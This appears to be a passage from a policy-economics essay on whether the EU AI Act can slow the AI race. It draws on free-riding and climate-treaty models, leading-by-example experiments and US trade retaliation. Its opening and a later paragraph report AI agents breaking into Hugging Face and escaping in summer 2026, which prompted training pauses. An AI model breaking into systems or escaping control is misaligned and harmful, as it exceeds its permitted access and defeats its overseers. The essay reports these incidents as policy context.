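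Companies did pause some work that summer. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported that in September, after more trouble with its agents, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

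These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for weeks without waiting for an agreement. They are weak evidence that one would stop for the world's benefit, because each company was dealing with failures in its own systems and had its own reputation and legal position to protect. They also tell us little about how rivals respond. Competitors kept releasing models, but they had trained those models earlier, and a few weeks gave them little time to change their plans.

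That September, Amodei argued for a broader slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The only measure Anthropic committed to on its own was the outside evaluators, which Altman pledged to match, according to the news agency ANI. So OpenAI quickly agreed to a measure that does little to slow either company, but neither promised to slow down alone.

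In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, companies can slow down and resume, and a leader may benefit from pausing while its follower catches up. Both companies race when the danger is low, and holding back is in their own interest when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. Restraint is harder to maintain if companies can hide their internal models' capabilities, because one company can build a lead before the other notices.

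Both papers suggest that the reasoning might extend to the United States and China, but there are several reasons for caution. The US government could impose one rule on both Anthropic and OpenAI, but no authority could do the same for the United States and China. When OpenAI pauses, other American companies keep the country's lead, so the pause is weak evidence of whether the country would risk losing it. States may also fear military defeat, which is worse than losing customers. On the other hand, a company in these models counts a catastrophe only as the end of its profits, so a government that also counts its citizens' lives has more reason to hold back.

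### What the EU can learn

The warning that China will overtake anyone who regulates applies mainly to the United States, because the EU has little lead to lose. Europeans may still care whether the United States or China is ahead, but the warning doesn't show that the AI Act does Europe more harm than good.

Gan's result about rules that backfire also applies only weakly to the Act. The harmful rules in that model slow the leader's research at its most advanced stage. A developer that delays a European launch to finish its tests can keep training its next model, and compliance takes only a small part of its budget. The result would matter more if the EU used its market power to make American laboratories slow their research while Chinese ones, which sell little in Europe, continued theirs.

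If a leader wanted to slow down, the EU could help by making the leader's work harder to copy. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. If the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer, the global risk falls from 29% to 18%, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger. The Act's duty to protect models against theft solves only part of the problem, because a follower can also learn from published research and models that anyone can download.

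However, the EU cannot expect its own restraint to slow the race as a leader's might. In the optimistic models, restraint slows the race because a competitor that slows down gives the others less reason to hurry. American and Chinese laboratories are hurrying mainly because of each other, so they would barely change their plans if Europe built more slowly.

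## Whether other governments follow, ease off or push back

A government outside Europe can respond to the AI Act by passing a similar law, which could cover developers and uses that the European rules miss. It can also put off its own law because Europe is already paying for the tests, or threaten European exports until the Commission treats that country's companies more leniently. The calculations so far held other governments' policies fixed, so they underestimate the Act's value if some governments follow and overestimate it if they relax their rules or retaliate.

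### Why others might do less

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, concluded that when one country cuts its pollution by more than its own interest requires, other countries tend to cut less, because cleaner air makes their own cuts less urgent.

The same can happen with AI safety. Suppose two governments, A and B, each benefit from every unit of safety that either supplies. The next unit is worth 12 minus the total already supplied, and its cost to a government equals the number of units that government supplies. At four units each, the next unit is worth 4 and costs 4, so neither wants to change. A then goes up to six to set an example. If B stayed at four, its last unit would cost 4 and be worth only 2, so B cuts back to three, where cost and value are both 3. A's two extra units therefore raise the total by only one, from eight to nine.

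Hoel finds the same pattern when countries act separately, with total pollution falling by less than the first country's cut. If the countries negotiate afterwards, total pollution can rise, because the country that went first has already made some of the cuts it could have offered.

In a 1994 model by the economist Hal Varian, a party can avoid paying by going first. Suppose the EU would buy ten units of safety research if nobody else bought any, and the United States would buy eight. If they decide at the same time, the EU buys ten and the United States buys none. But if the EU can commit in advance to buying nothing, the United States will buy eight. The EU then gets eight units for free instead of paying for ten, which it will prefer if the two want similar amounts. If the EU instead bought five units first, the United States would buy only three, so the total would still be eight.

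A government that wanted to exploit Varian's logic would announce early that it would not regulate. The EU instead committed early to regulating. The American federal government has acted more like the first mover in Varian's model, although its stated reasons concern innovation and China.

Trade complicates these predictions. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) splits a country's response to pollution cuts abroad into free riding, leakage and a change in income, which affects how much people will pay for a clean environment. These effects can oppose one another, so a country that trades with the first mover will not necessarily pollute more when the first mover cuts its pollution.

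### Why others might do more

In Hoel's and Varian's models, governments already know what safety is worth to them. When some know more than others, a government's willingness to make a sacrifice can show the others what it knows. Hermalin's *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998) considers a leader who knows whether a project is worthwhile but has a reason to exaggerate, since she gains when others work harder. Her followers have no reason to trust her word alone, but they can believe her if she puts in effort that she would not put into a bad project.

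Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested this idea with 192 students in Nottingham. In each of 18 rounds, a leader and a follower chose between keeping 40 pence and contributing. A contribution paid both players 0, 30 or 60 pence, each equally likely, and only the leader knew the amount.

A follower who cannot see the leader's choice should keep his 40 pence, because contributing it brings him 30 pence on average. If he sees the leader contribute, he can rule out a return of zero. The other two possible returns average 45 pence, so he should contribute too. The leader then gains from contributing even when the return is 30 pence, because two contributions bring her 60. She has no reason to trick him when the return is zero, because she would lose her own 40 pence.

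The students mostly behaved this way. Followers copied a contribution 81% of the time and a refusal 92% of the time. When the return was 30 pence, 75% of leaders contributed when the follower could see them, compared with 15% when the follower could not. Total contributions were about 50% higher with visible leaders. But when both players knew the return, having one player go first made no difference to the total, which suggests that followers were responding to information rather than returning a favour.

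Potters and colleagues also point out where the two theories differ. In Hermalin's model, one person's effort never makes another's less valuable. They note that letting the leader go first will often reduce contributions when one person's effort does make another's less valuable.

The example of A and B can include both effects. Suppose A's move from four units to six convinces B that AI is more dangerous than it thought, so that B now values the next unit at 14 minus the total instead of 12. B then stays at four. If B revises the figure to 16, it goes up to five. In this example,

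B does more if the rise in its estimate of the danger > A's extra effort

with both measured in the same units. More generally, others follow when the leader's action raises what they think further safety is worth by more than the leader's own contribution lowers it.

By this test, the AI Act is a fairly weak signal. American laboratories know more about their models than the Commission does, and much of the compliance cost falls on foreign companies. The South Korean or Brazilian government could reasonably conclude that Europeans were worried, without concluding that they had information others lacked. An American order to stop training a model would be much more persuasive, because the United States has better access to the evidence and more to lose. The EU could make its example more informative by publishing what it learns from incident reports and tests, as far as confidentiality allows.

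A costly action can also reveal how much harm a country expects to suffer. Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, modelled countries that choose their emissions before negotiating an agreement, when each knows only its own expected damage. A country that expects severe damage may cut early and deeply to prove it. If the others accept that the problem is more serious, they agree to larger cuts, but the agreement will also require more of that country. Whether early action benefits it depends on which effect is larger.

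### Followers in the laboratory

Some people follow an example even when it teaches them nothing. In "Are People Conditionally Cooperative?" (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A token was worth more to its owner if she kept it, but more to the group if she contributed it. Each student wrote down how much she would contribute for each average amount the others might give. Half gave more when others gave more. About 30% gave nothing regardless of what the others gave, and 14% gave more as the others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. The students who consistently gave more when others did still tended to give slightly less than the others.

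In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (2007), Werner Güth and colleagues let one member of each group contribute before the rest. These groups contributed more than groups in which everyone decided at once, and they contributed most when the leader could also exclude people. Yet only a minority of groups managed to appoint a leader when they had to choose one themselves. The EU partly has the power to exclude, since it can bar a company from its market, but it cannot stop a country such as Brazil from benefiting if its rules lead to fewer engineered epidemics.

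Students also punish a leader who tries to free ride. *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested Varian's model and confirmed that contributions could be lower when people took turns. But after seeing an early mover give little, some late contributors gave less than was in their own interest, so going first did not bring the advantage Varian predicted.

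The wider evidence on leading by example is mixed. Yu and Kocher (2020) list five studies in which it raised contributions and six in which its effect was weak or statistically insignificant. Researchers also disagree about why it works. Meidinger, in *Leadership by Signaling in Teams*, reports an experiment on Hermalin's theory in which leadership worked mainly through reciprocity, contrary to what Potters and colleagues found.

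Governments differ from these students in ways that make them less likely to follow a leader. A minister who follows is spending other people's money, rather than risking a few pounds of her own as a student does, and may have to explain the decision to an industry that employs those people.

### Whether voters wait for other countries

Climate surveys give little sign that voters' resentment of free riders would make it hard for a government to act alone. In "Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change" (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. Few supported a policy of burning less fossil fuel only if other countries did the same. Support was much stronger for sanctioning or shaming polluters, especially those breaking a treaty. In "How Robust Is Public Support for Unilateral Climate Policy?" (2015), Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer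 used survey experiments in the United States and India and found broad, fairly stable support for acting alone.

Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found in 2013 that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred climate agreements that more countries had joined and disliked expensive ones.

Polling on AI points the same way, though less clearly. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. A poll like this can't show how much support depends on whether China accepts similar limits, but an experiment could, by telling half the respondents that China had accepted them and the other half that it had refused.

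In "Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma" (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that governments adopt or reject climate policy with little regard to what other countries do. In their view, free riding by other countries matters less than the conflict at home between those who would gain from the policy and those who would pay for it, such as coal companies.

European AI policy offers some support. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes how France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models and then, about 18 months later, joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Other countries had not weakened their laws in the meantime, but France now had its own AI company, Mistral. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former French minister, warned that high compliance costs could kill the company.

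Still, Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence does not rule out free riding. Suppose each unit of safety is worth €50 million to a country, no matter how many units the world already has. The country will supply only the units that cost less than €50 million, whatever its neighbours do. It doesn't react to their policies, but it still does too little because it ignores what each unit is worth to everyone else. Free riding therefore explains why even the most active countries stop too early, although domestic conflict can explain which countries act and when.

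### Laws since the AI Act

Several governments have adopted binding rules for frontier models since the EU did. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, as did California's SB 53, the first American state law on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then amended it to resemble California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

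| | EU | South Korea | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the strictest duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26, with further conditions | 10^26, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish and follow a safety framework |
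| Reporting of serious incidents | Without undue delay | A system for monitoring and responding to incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (under €20,000) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All four laws require developers to look for dangers and plan for incidents, but they differ greatly in strength. A large developer could be fined hundreds of millions of euros in Europe but less than €20,000 in South Korea, whose government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. California's law depends heavily on publicity, since it punishes a company for breaking its own published framework but lets the company decide much of what the framework contains.

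Similar laws may have a common cause even if neither copied the other, and distinctive details can help to distinguish the two cases. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and California had already used it in a 2024 bill that its governor vetoed. South Korea also chose that number, although other parts of its law look more European, such as special duties for "high-impact" uses and the requirement that foreign companies appoint a local representative. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the AI Act, so they cannot have copied the Act's final text.

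Brazil is a clearer case of borrowing. In December 2024 its Senate approved a bill that sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and applies the idea of systemic risk to general-purpose models. The bill, which then went to the Chamber of Deputies, would set a maximum fine of 50 million reais or 2% of revenue. Greenleaf cites Chile as another country emulating the Act. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also regulates AI by risk.

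Other governments have chosen lighter rules. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI research and use and carries no penalties. Britain repeatedly delayed its own bill. Kraus adds that the G7's 2025 statement on AI did not include the word "safety", two years after the group wrote a code of conduct that covered dangers such as self-replicating models.

The timing and stated reasons suggest that this change had different causes from the easing off that Hoel predicted, which it resembles. Kraus attributes the change to the Trump administration, competition with China, lobbying, and evidence that AI was becoming profitable. Several of these governments, including some inside the EU, thought that European rules went too far, whereas a government relying on European tests would have no need to complain about them.

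The United States had more success as an example when it acted. Kraus quotes a former adviser to President Biden as saying that the G7 code was "built heavily upon" promises that leading companies had made to the White House. The promises were voluntary, but they came from the country whose companies build most frontier models. This is consistent with the idea that governments follow those they think are best informed.

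Europeans also benefit from California's law while bearing almost none of the burden. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so the state is a developer jurisdiction in its own right, and its rules cover internal use, a stage that the AI Act mostly misses. Where the two laws require the same test, the second adds little as long as both governments enforce theirs, but it provides a backup if either one stops.

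### What a copy leaves out

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that the EU could export its law without exporting its values. They note that the EU has no general power to legislate to protect fundamental rights, so it based the AI Act largely on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed the method it uses for product safety.

That method treats risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. This works reasonably well for a faulty lift but less well for a welfare system that slightly disadvantages the same family at every stage, because no single decision does serious damage. The Act also leaves providers to turn abstract legal duties into software, with help from private standards bodies in which the public has little say. A mistaken reading of the law can then become part of a large system that is slow to change.

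A national parliament does not share the EU's constitutional problem and can legislate for rights directly, so if it copies the Act, it adopts a workaround it doesn't need. Almada and Radu also worry that the EU could find it harder to correct the Act's weaknesses through international agreements once other countries have built their laws around those weaknesses.

They were writing about a draft, whereas the final Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights and gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. A country that borrows from another's law can also add what it thinks is missing, as Brazil's bill does by giving people rights to contest decisions and ask for human review.

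The criticism applies less to the frontier rules. Probability and severity are a sensible way to think about an engineered epidemic, even if nobody knows the probability. But a country that copies those rules without having skilled inspectors may collect safety reports it cannot check. If the developer has already sent the same report to Brussels, the copied law adds paperwork and hardly any safety. A smaller country might do better to require developers to give it the documents they give the AI Office, and spend its money on local problems such as fraud in its own language.

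### American attempts to stop the states

Kraus recounts that in 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them. The House approved a ten-year ban in May, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. A broad ban could also have covered laws on ordinary harms, such as the Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring, which took effect in January 2026.

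In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's rules stay in force unless Congress or a court removes them. But the order can still discourage other states from passing AI laws, because they would risk legal fees and lost grants.

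Supporters of a federal override reasonably argue that a developer facing 50 different incident forms will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on testing. That is a reason to pass one good federal law, but the ban that Congress considered would have blocked state laws without replacing them.

An override of this kind would make the AI Act more valuable, because without California's requirements American developers might drop some tests if Brussels did not require them. But it would also remove an independent source of enforcement and leave more of the work to the EU's small staff. Federal officials might find an override easier to accept because European rules would still keep American models under some supervision. That would be free riding in Hoel's sense, though there is no sign that it is their motive.

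### Trade threats and what they could cost

American resistance to European digital law began before the AI Act. The Brussels Times traces much of it to the Digital Services Act of 2022, which many Americans saw as an attack on free speech. In January 2025, Trump described European fines against Apple, Google and Meta as a form of taxation. The next month he ordered officials to prepare tariffs and other measures against foreign policies, such as digital taxes, that harm American companies. Kraus reports that his administration also lobbied against carrying out the AI Act. When the administration renamed the US AI safety institute, it told the institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments.

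The threats became more specific later that year. In August, Trump threatened additional tariffs on, and limits on chip exports to, countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December, the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in retaliation. These disputes were mainly about digital taxes, online content and competition law, so repealing the AI Act would probably not have ended them.

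In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling made it harder to impose sudden tariffs over digital rules, but other routes remain, including Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government impose tariffs after investigating unfair foreign practices.

Canada's experience shows that threats can work. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on digital services, and Canada withdrew the tax within days, giving up an expected C$7.2 billion over five years. The EU can hold out for longer because it sends about a fifth of its exports outside the bloc to the United States, compared with about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports. The EU also has a law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, that allows it to retaliate.

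By a rough calculation, US retaliation could cost Europe about €15 billion a year. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If the United States added a tariff of ten percentage points, European exporters might cut their prices by 2% to keep customers and still lose a tenth of their sales. Assuming a 10% profit on the lost sales, they would lose about €5 billion on those and €10 billion from the price cut on the rest. American buyers would pay most of the tariff.

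Two years of this would equal the entire €30 billion that the EU paid for its rules over ten years in the earlier worked example. But only retaliation that the AI rules provoke should count as their cost:

| Yearly chance that AI rules provoke the tariff | Expected cost over ten years | Cut in catastrophe risk at which the rules pay for Europeans (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | 0.0022 |
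| 1% | €1.5 billion | 0.0023 |
| 5% | €7.5 billion | 0.0028 |
| 20% | €30 billion | 0.0044 |

These inputs are guesses, and a tariff on all goods is a severe response to rules that cost American developers perhaps tens of millions of euros a year. Even so, retaliation could easily cost more than compliance, and a tariff would hurt businesses that have nothing to do with AI, such as German carmakers and Irish drug factories.

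The EU could avoid a tariff by enforcing its rules less strictly, which would be harder to see than repealing them. The AI Office might accept a weak safety report or settle for a smaller fine. In that case, American pressure would reduce safety rather than exports, both in the EU and in countries that benefit from European rules without sharing the burden.

### Whether any bloc can set the rules

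Anu Bradford's case for European leadership rests on political appeal as well as market size. In *Digital Empires* (2023), she contrasts an American model based on trust in companies, a Chinese one that serves the state and a European one that protects individual rights. She argues that many democratic governments have lost faith in the American model and don't want the Chinese one, which makes Europe's the natural choice for them. In "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation" (2024), she blames Europe's weakness in technology less on regulation than on harsh bankruptcy laws and the scarce capital and divided market that Draghi also criticised. If she is right, a country could copy European rules without copying Europe's economic problems.

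In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok doubts that the EU's AI rules will spread abroad as its privacy rules did. The Brussels Effect is passive, because it depends on foreign companies wanting to sell in Europe. The United States and China now support their AI industries with subsidies and export controls, while other countries want models trained in their own languages and data kept within their borders. A government that sees AI as a matter of national independence has less reason to accept EU rules. Mok still sees an opening for Europe, because China promotes its own plan for global AI governance and the United States has shown little interest in international cooperation. He wants the EU to compete openly for influence and rely less on the pull of its market.

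National AI models might make other governments less able to rely on EU rules and more likely to pass their own. A model built in South Korea for Korean users may never come under the EU's AI Act, so the South Korean government can't count on the EU to check it. That gives it a reason to pass its own law, which could borrow from the EU's.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, go further than Mok and predict that no bloc will impose its rules on the others. In their account, governments regulate, companies comply or move their activities elsewhere, and governments then decide whether to extend their laws abroad. The outcome depends on how strongly governments disagree and how much companies lose by making different versions of a product. When Apple put USB-C ports on iPhones worldwide after the EU required them, no other government cared enough about the old port to object.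 AI is different because governments connect it with military and economic power. Lancieri and colleagues therefore expect fragmentation, with occasional bursts of cooperation between countries with similar interests.

They also warn that companies can play governments against each other. A country that attracts developers with lax rules gains jobs and taxes while other countries bear part of the risk, much as Ireland drew technology companies with low taxes at the expense of other EU members. They cite the California governor's 2024 veto as an early success for companies that invoked the innovation race.

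A year later the same governor signed SB 53, so the race to the bottom was weaker than that example suggested. SB 53 was lighter than the bill he had vetoed, which may explain why he signed it. Because the stakes are high, governments are likely to reject foreign rules that would slow their best developers. They have less reason to reject a duty to publish a safety framework, which would add little work for a leading laboratory because it probably has one already. By Lancieri and colleagues' own reasoning, different national rules can coexist when companies can adapt to each cheaply.

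Lancieri and colleagues say their forecast would change if a consensus grew that AI threatens humanity and calls for safeguards like those on nuclear weapons. They saw no such consensus in 2025. When AI agents escaped in the summer of 2026, the European Union and the United States had the same evidence to consider, but the EU responded with formal requests under its law and the US with a voluntary accord.

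## Agreements and clubs that make free riding costly

A government that won't copy Europe's rules may still join an agreement if staying out would leave it worse off. EU membership already works this way. The EU's Court of Justice can fine a member state that refuses to apply the AI Act, but no court has that power over Brazil, China or the United States.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett explains that a treaty's terms have to make membership worthwhile, because countries choose whether to join and nobody can reliably force a member to keep its word. A treaty is self-enforcing when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given how the others would respond. Barrett notes that countries have an excellent record of complying with treaties they have signed. But a country can free ride without breaking a promise if it never signs,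 and he considers free riding much harder to deter than noncompliance.

### Why stable coalitions can be small

Suppose there are 20 identical countries, and each can spend 10 on AI safety. Each contribution gives every country, including the one that pays, a benefit of 3. No country contributes alone, because it would pay 10 to get 3. If all 20 contribute, each receives 60 and pays 10, a gain of 50.

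Suppose some of them form a coalition that does whatever is best for its members as a group. With three members, a contribution costs 10 and brings them 9 in total, so they contribute nothing. With four, it brings them 12, so all four contribute.

| Members of the coalition | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 19 | 47 | 57 |
| 20 | 50 | No outsiders |

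The coalition of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three stop contributing, and the one that left gets 0 instead of the 2 it got as a member. A fifth country would get 5 by joining but already gets 12 by staying out. The 20 countries together gain 200, which is 20% of the 1,000 they could have gained.

In this example, fewer countries join when each contribution is worth more. A coalition starts contributing as soon as its members' combined benefit exceeds the cost. A larger benefit means that fewer members are enough, and the other countries can free-ride on them.

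| Benefit of one contribution to each country | Stable coalition | Gain to each country if all 20 take part | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 | 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 4 | 50 | 20% |
| 6 | 2 | 110 | 10% |

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this problem with two models and found that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. In the second model, countries meet repeatedly and can punish each other, but a threat of punishment deters only if they would still want to carry it out. In one example, 19 countries could threaten to stop contributing if the twentieth left, but each would lose 47 by stopping, and they would probably agree to carry on without it.

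AI may be an easier case than climate change, because the United States and China host most of the leading developers. An agreement between them would cover a large share of the danger even if no other country joined. But the example also assumes that countries are identical and care only about safety, whereas each of these two would worry about the other getting ahead.

### Changing what outsiders get

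Countries can write a treaty that takes effect only when enough of them have joined. If the treaty in the example needed all 20 countries, each would choose between gaining 50 and gaining nothing, so all would join. But the same weakness remains, because if one refused, the other 19 could drop the clause and still gain 47 each. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had to be ratified by 55 countries, including developed countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. When the United States pulled out in 2001, the others went ahead, and the treaty took effect in 2005 after Russia ratified it.

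Barrett argues that when a treaty has to enforce itself, paying countries to join has virtually no effect by itself on how much cooperation the treaty can sustain. Rich countries can free-ride on each other's payments just as they can on each other's pollution cuts. For instance, if the EU paid to train Kenya's AI inspectors, Japan would have less reason to pay for their training.

Trade restrictions are more promising because they make it worse to be an outsider. Suppose each member's restrictions reduce each outsider's payoff by 1. A country that joins loses 10 and gains 3, a net loss of 7, but avoids a penalty equal to the number of members. Once eight countries have joined, every other country gains by joining too, so all 20 become members. With fewer than eight members, outsiders gain nothing by joining.

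A minimum-participation clause solves this start-up problem. Early signatories risk nothing if neither the contributions nor the restrictions begin until enough countries have signed. The required number of signatories would be higher if the restrictions also hurt members. If each member lost 0.25 for every outsider it stopped trading with, ten countries would have to join before the rest followed.

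The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, penalizes countries that stay out by banning trade in ozone-depleting substances between members and non-members. Every country eventually joined. It also paid developing countries to cut their use of these substances, and Barrett thinks the difficult part was getting rich countries to provide the money.

But the Protocol had an advantage that most AI agreements would lack. Cass Sunstein, in "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007), cites an American government estimate that the United States would have gained more than $1.3 trillion by cutting these substances on its own, at a cost of $21 billion, so it had a reason to act whatever other countries did. Manufacturers could also develop substitutes that did nearly the same job, whereas a developer told not to train its next model has no equivalent product to sell.

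### Nordhaus's climate club

In "Climate Clubs" (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asked how large a penalty would have to be to deter free riding. Members of his proposed club agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members, even goods that caused hardly any emissions. He preferred this to taxing the carbon in each product, because such a tax is complicated to calculate and misses most of a country's emissions. A small tariff also costs members little, since foreign sellers may lower their prices to keep customers, so members are less tempted to drop it.

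Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no club formed. When the club required a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% was enough to attract nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff did not attract them all.

This suggests that governments could use small penalties to spread modest AI rules. A small tariff might persuade a country to make its developers publish safety frameworks, which most leading developers already have. It would be very unlikely to persuade the United States to stop training frontier models, because Washington would weigh lost exports against losing the lead in a technology it considers vital to its military.

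### The EU's carbon border levy

The EU already makes some outsiders pay through its carbon border levy, which has applied to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity since January 2026. Importers will not buy the first certificates until February 2027. The charge starts at a small fraction of its full level, which it reaches in 2034, as the EU phases out free emission permits for its own factories.

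The levy is less harsh than Nordhaus's tariff. It depends on the emissions from making each product, so a clean Turkish steel mill pays little even if the Turkish government does nothing about climate change. It also applies only to imports into the EU, so a dirty mill pays nothing on steel it sells at home. The levy still gives governments a reason to act, because importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose making a tonne of Turkish steel for export to the EU causes two tonnes of emissions, and the full charge is €75 per tonne of emissions. If Turkey has no carbon price, the EU collects €150. If Turkey charges the same price, the €150 goes to the Turkish treasury instead, and the steelmaker is no worse off.

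Some trading partners have moved in this direction. The clearest response to the EU came from Turkey, which sends about 40% of its exports there. After years of preparing for the levy, Turkey passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for an emissions trading system. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, but it had been planning to extend the market since long before the levy, so European pressure may have affected only the timing. Britain plans its own border levy from 2027.

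Other governments have resisted. Russia began a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025, and India has repeatedly objected to the levy. That August, the European Commission promised the United States that it would work on applying the levy more flexibly. The levy therefore seems to work better on neighbours that sell a lot to Europe than on large powers that can retaliate.

The AI Act gives frontier developers no equivalent of the deduction. A South Korean developer has the same duties in Europe whether or not its own government has tested the model. The EU could change this by accepting foreign regulators' tests that meet its standards, and the Act already allows agreements under which foreign bodies certify some high-risk systems. Accepting the tests would make a South Korean law more useful to South Korean companies. But few governments would write a law to save their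 companies so little, since complying with the frontier rules may cost around €1 million per model, whereas a full carbon charge could add a quarter to the price of steel.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A stronger version would make access depend on a country's laws. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify whether jurisdictions, not companies or individual projects, meet international standards for overseeing AI. They argue in GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that national and regional rules cannot be enough when both the harms and the supply chains cross borders.

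*International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes two penalties for countries that fail to qualify for certification. Other states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised hardware and other inputs to them. A country might have to adopt both measures to be certified itself, so a member that kept selling chips to an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. This requirement is clever because countries would rather leave the burden of punishing outsiders to others.

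International bodies already work partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise airlines, and a country can refuse flights from places with poor supervision. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes foreign banks warier of dealing with them.

AI would be harder to police than aircraft because border officials can see where a plane comes from, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified chatbot to design part of a washing machine. As more companies use AI for ordinary work, a strict ban would cover almost everything an uncertified country sells. A narrower ban on models and online AI services would be more practical but hurt outsiders less. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move its most dangerous work into a military programme.

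Trade law would limit a certification scheme but not necessarily rule it out. WTO rules generally require countries to treat imports from all members equally, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting human life. In the closest precedent, the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998, the WTO's appeal judges accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how the United States applied it, because it required other countries to adopt essentially its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of those affected. In 2001, they accepted a revised version that recognised comparably effective programmes.

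An EU scheme would therefore have a better chance if it accepted different laws that achieved similar safety, and if the Commission first offered to negotiate with every country. But the WTO's appeal body has not worked since December 2019, when American objections to new judges left it with too few members, so a dispute could stay unresolved for years. The EU would probably have more to fear from retaliation than from a ruling. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, similarly warns that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may be neither credible nor legitimate.

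### What the EU could offer or withhold

The EU's largest asset is access to its market, but a threat to exclude a country is much less believable than a threat to exclude one company. Most customers could switch to another model if the Commission ordered one American model off the market. But if it barred them all because the United States had no federal law, Europeans would lose the chatbots they use most, and many companies would have to rebuild their software. So American officials could reasonably expect the EU to give in first.

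A group of countries would have more bargaining power than one acting alone. The EU accounts for about 18% of world output. With Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia, the combined share would be about 30%, slightly more than that of the United States. Members could recognise each other's tests and require the same safety report, so a developer that refused to comply would lose a much larger market. But these countries rely on American models, and most rely on American military protection, so each would be tempted to make its own deal with Washington.

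Europe's assets include ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest details on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make processors for Nvidia, so nearly every frontier developer depends on ASML indirectly. The Dutch government controls exports of these machines and has not allowed ASML to sell them to China.

Using ASML to put pressure on the United States would be slow and dangerous for Europe. Existing chipmaking machines would keep running, so halting new deliveries would mainly reduce the supply of chips in later years. Stopping repairs and spare parts would do damage sooner, but European companies would run short of chips too. ASML also depends on American technology, including light sources from its subsidiary in California, so the US government could disrupt its production. The threat would have little effect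 on a country like Brazil, which buys finished chips and has no factories that use ASML's machines. ASML would be most useful in an agreement that the United States had already joined, since members could use its sales and service records to help track where advanced chips are made.

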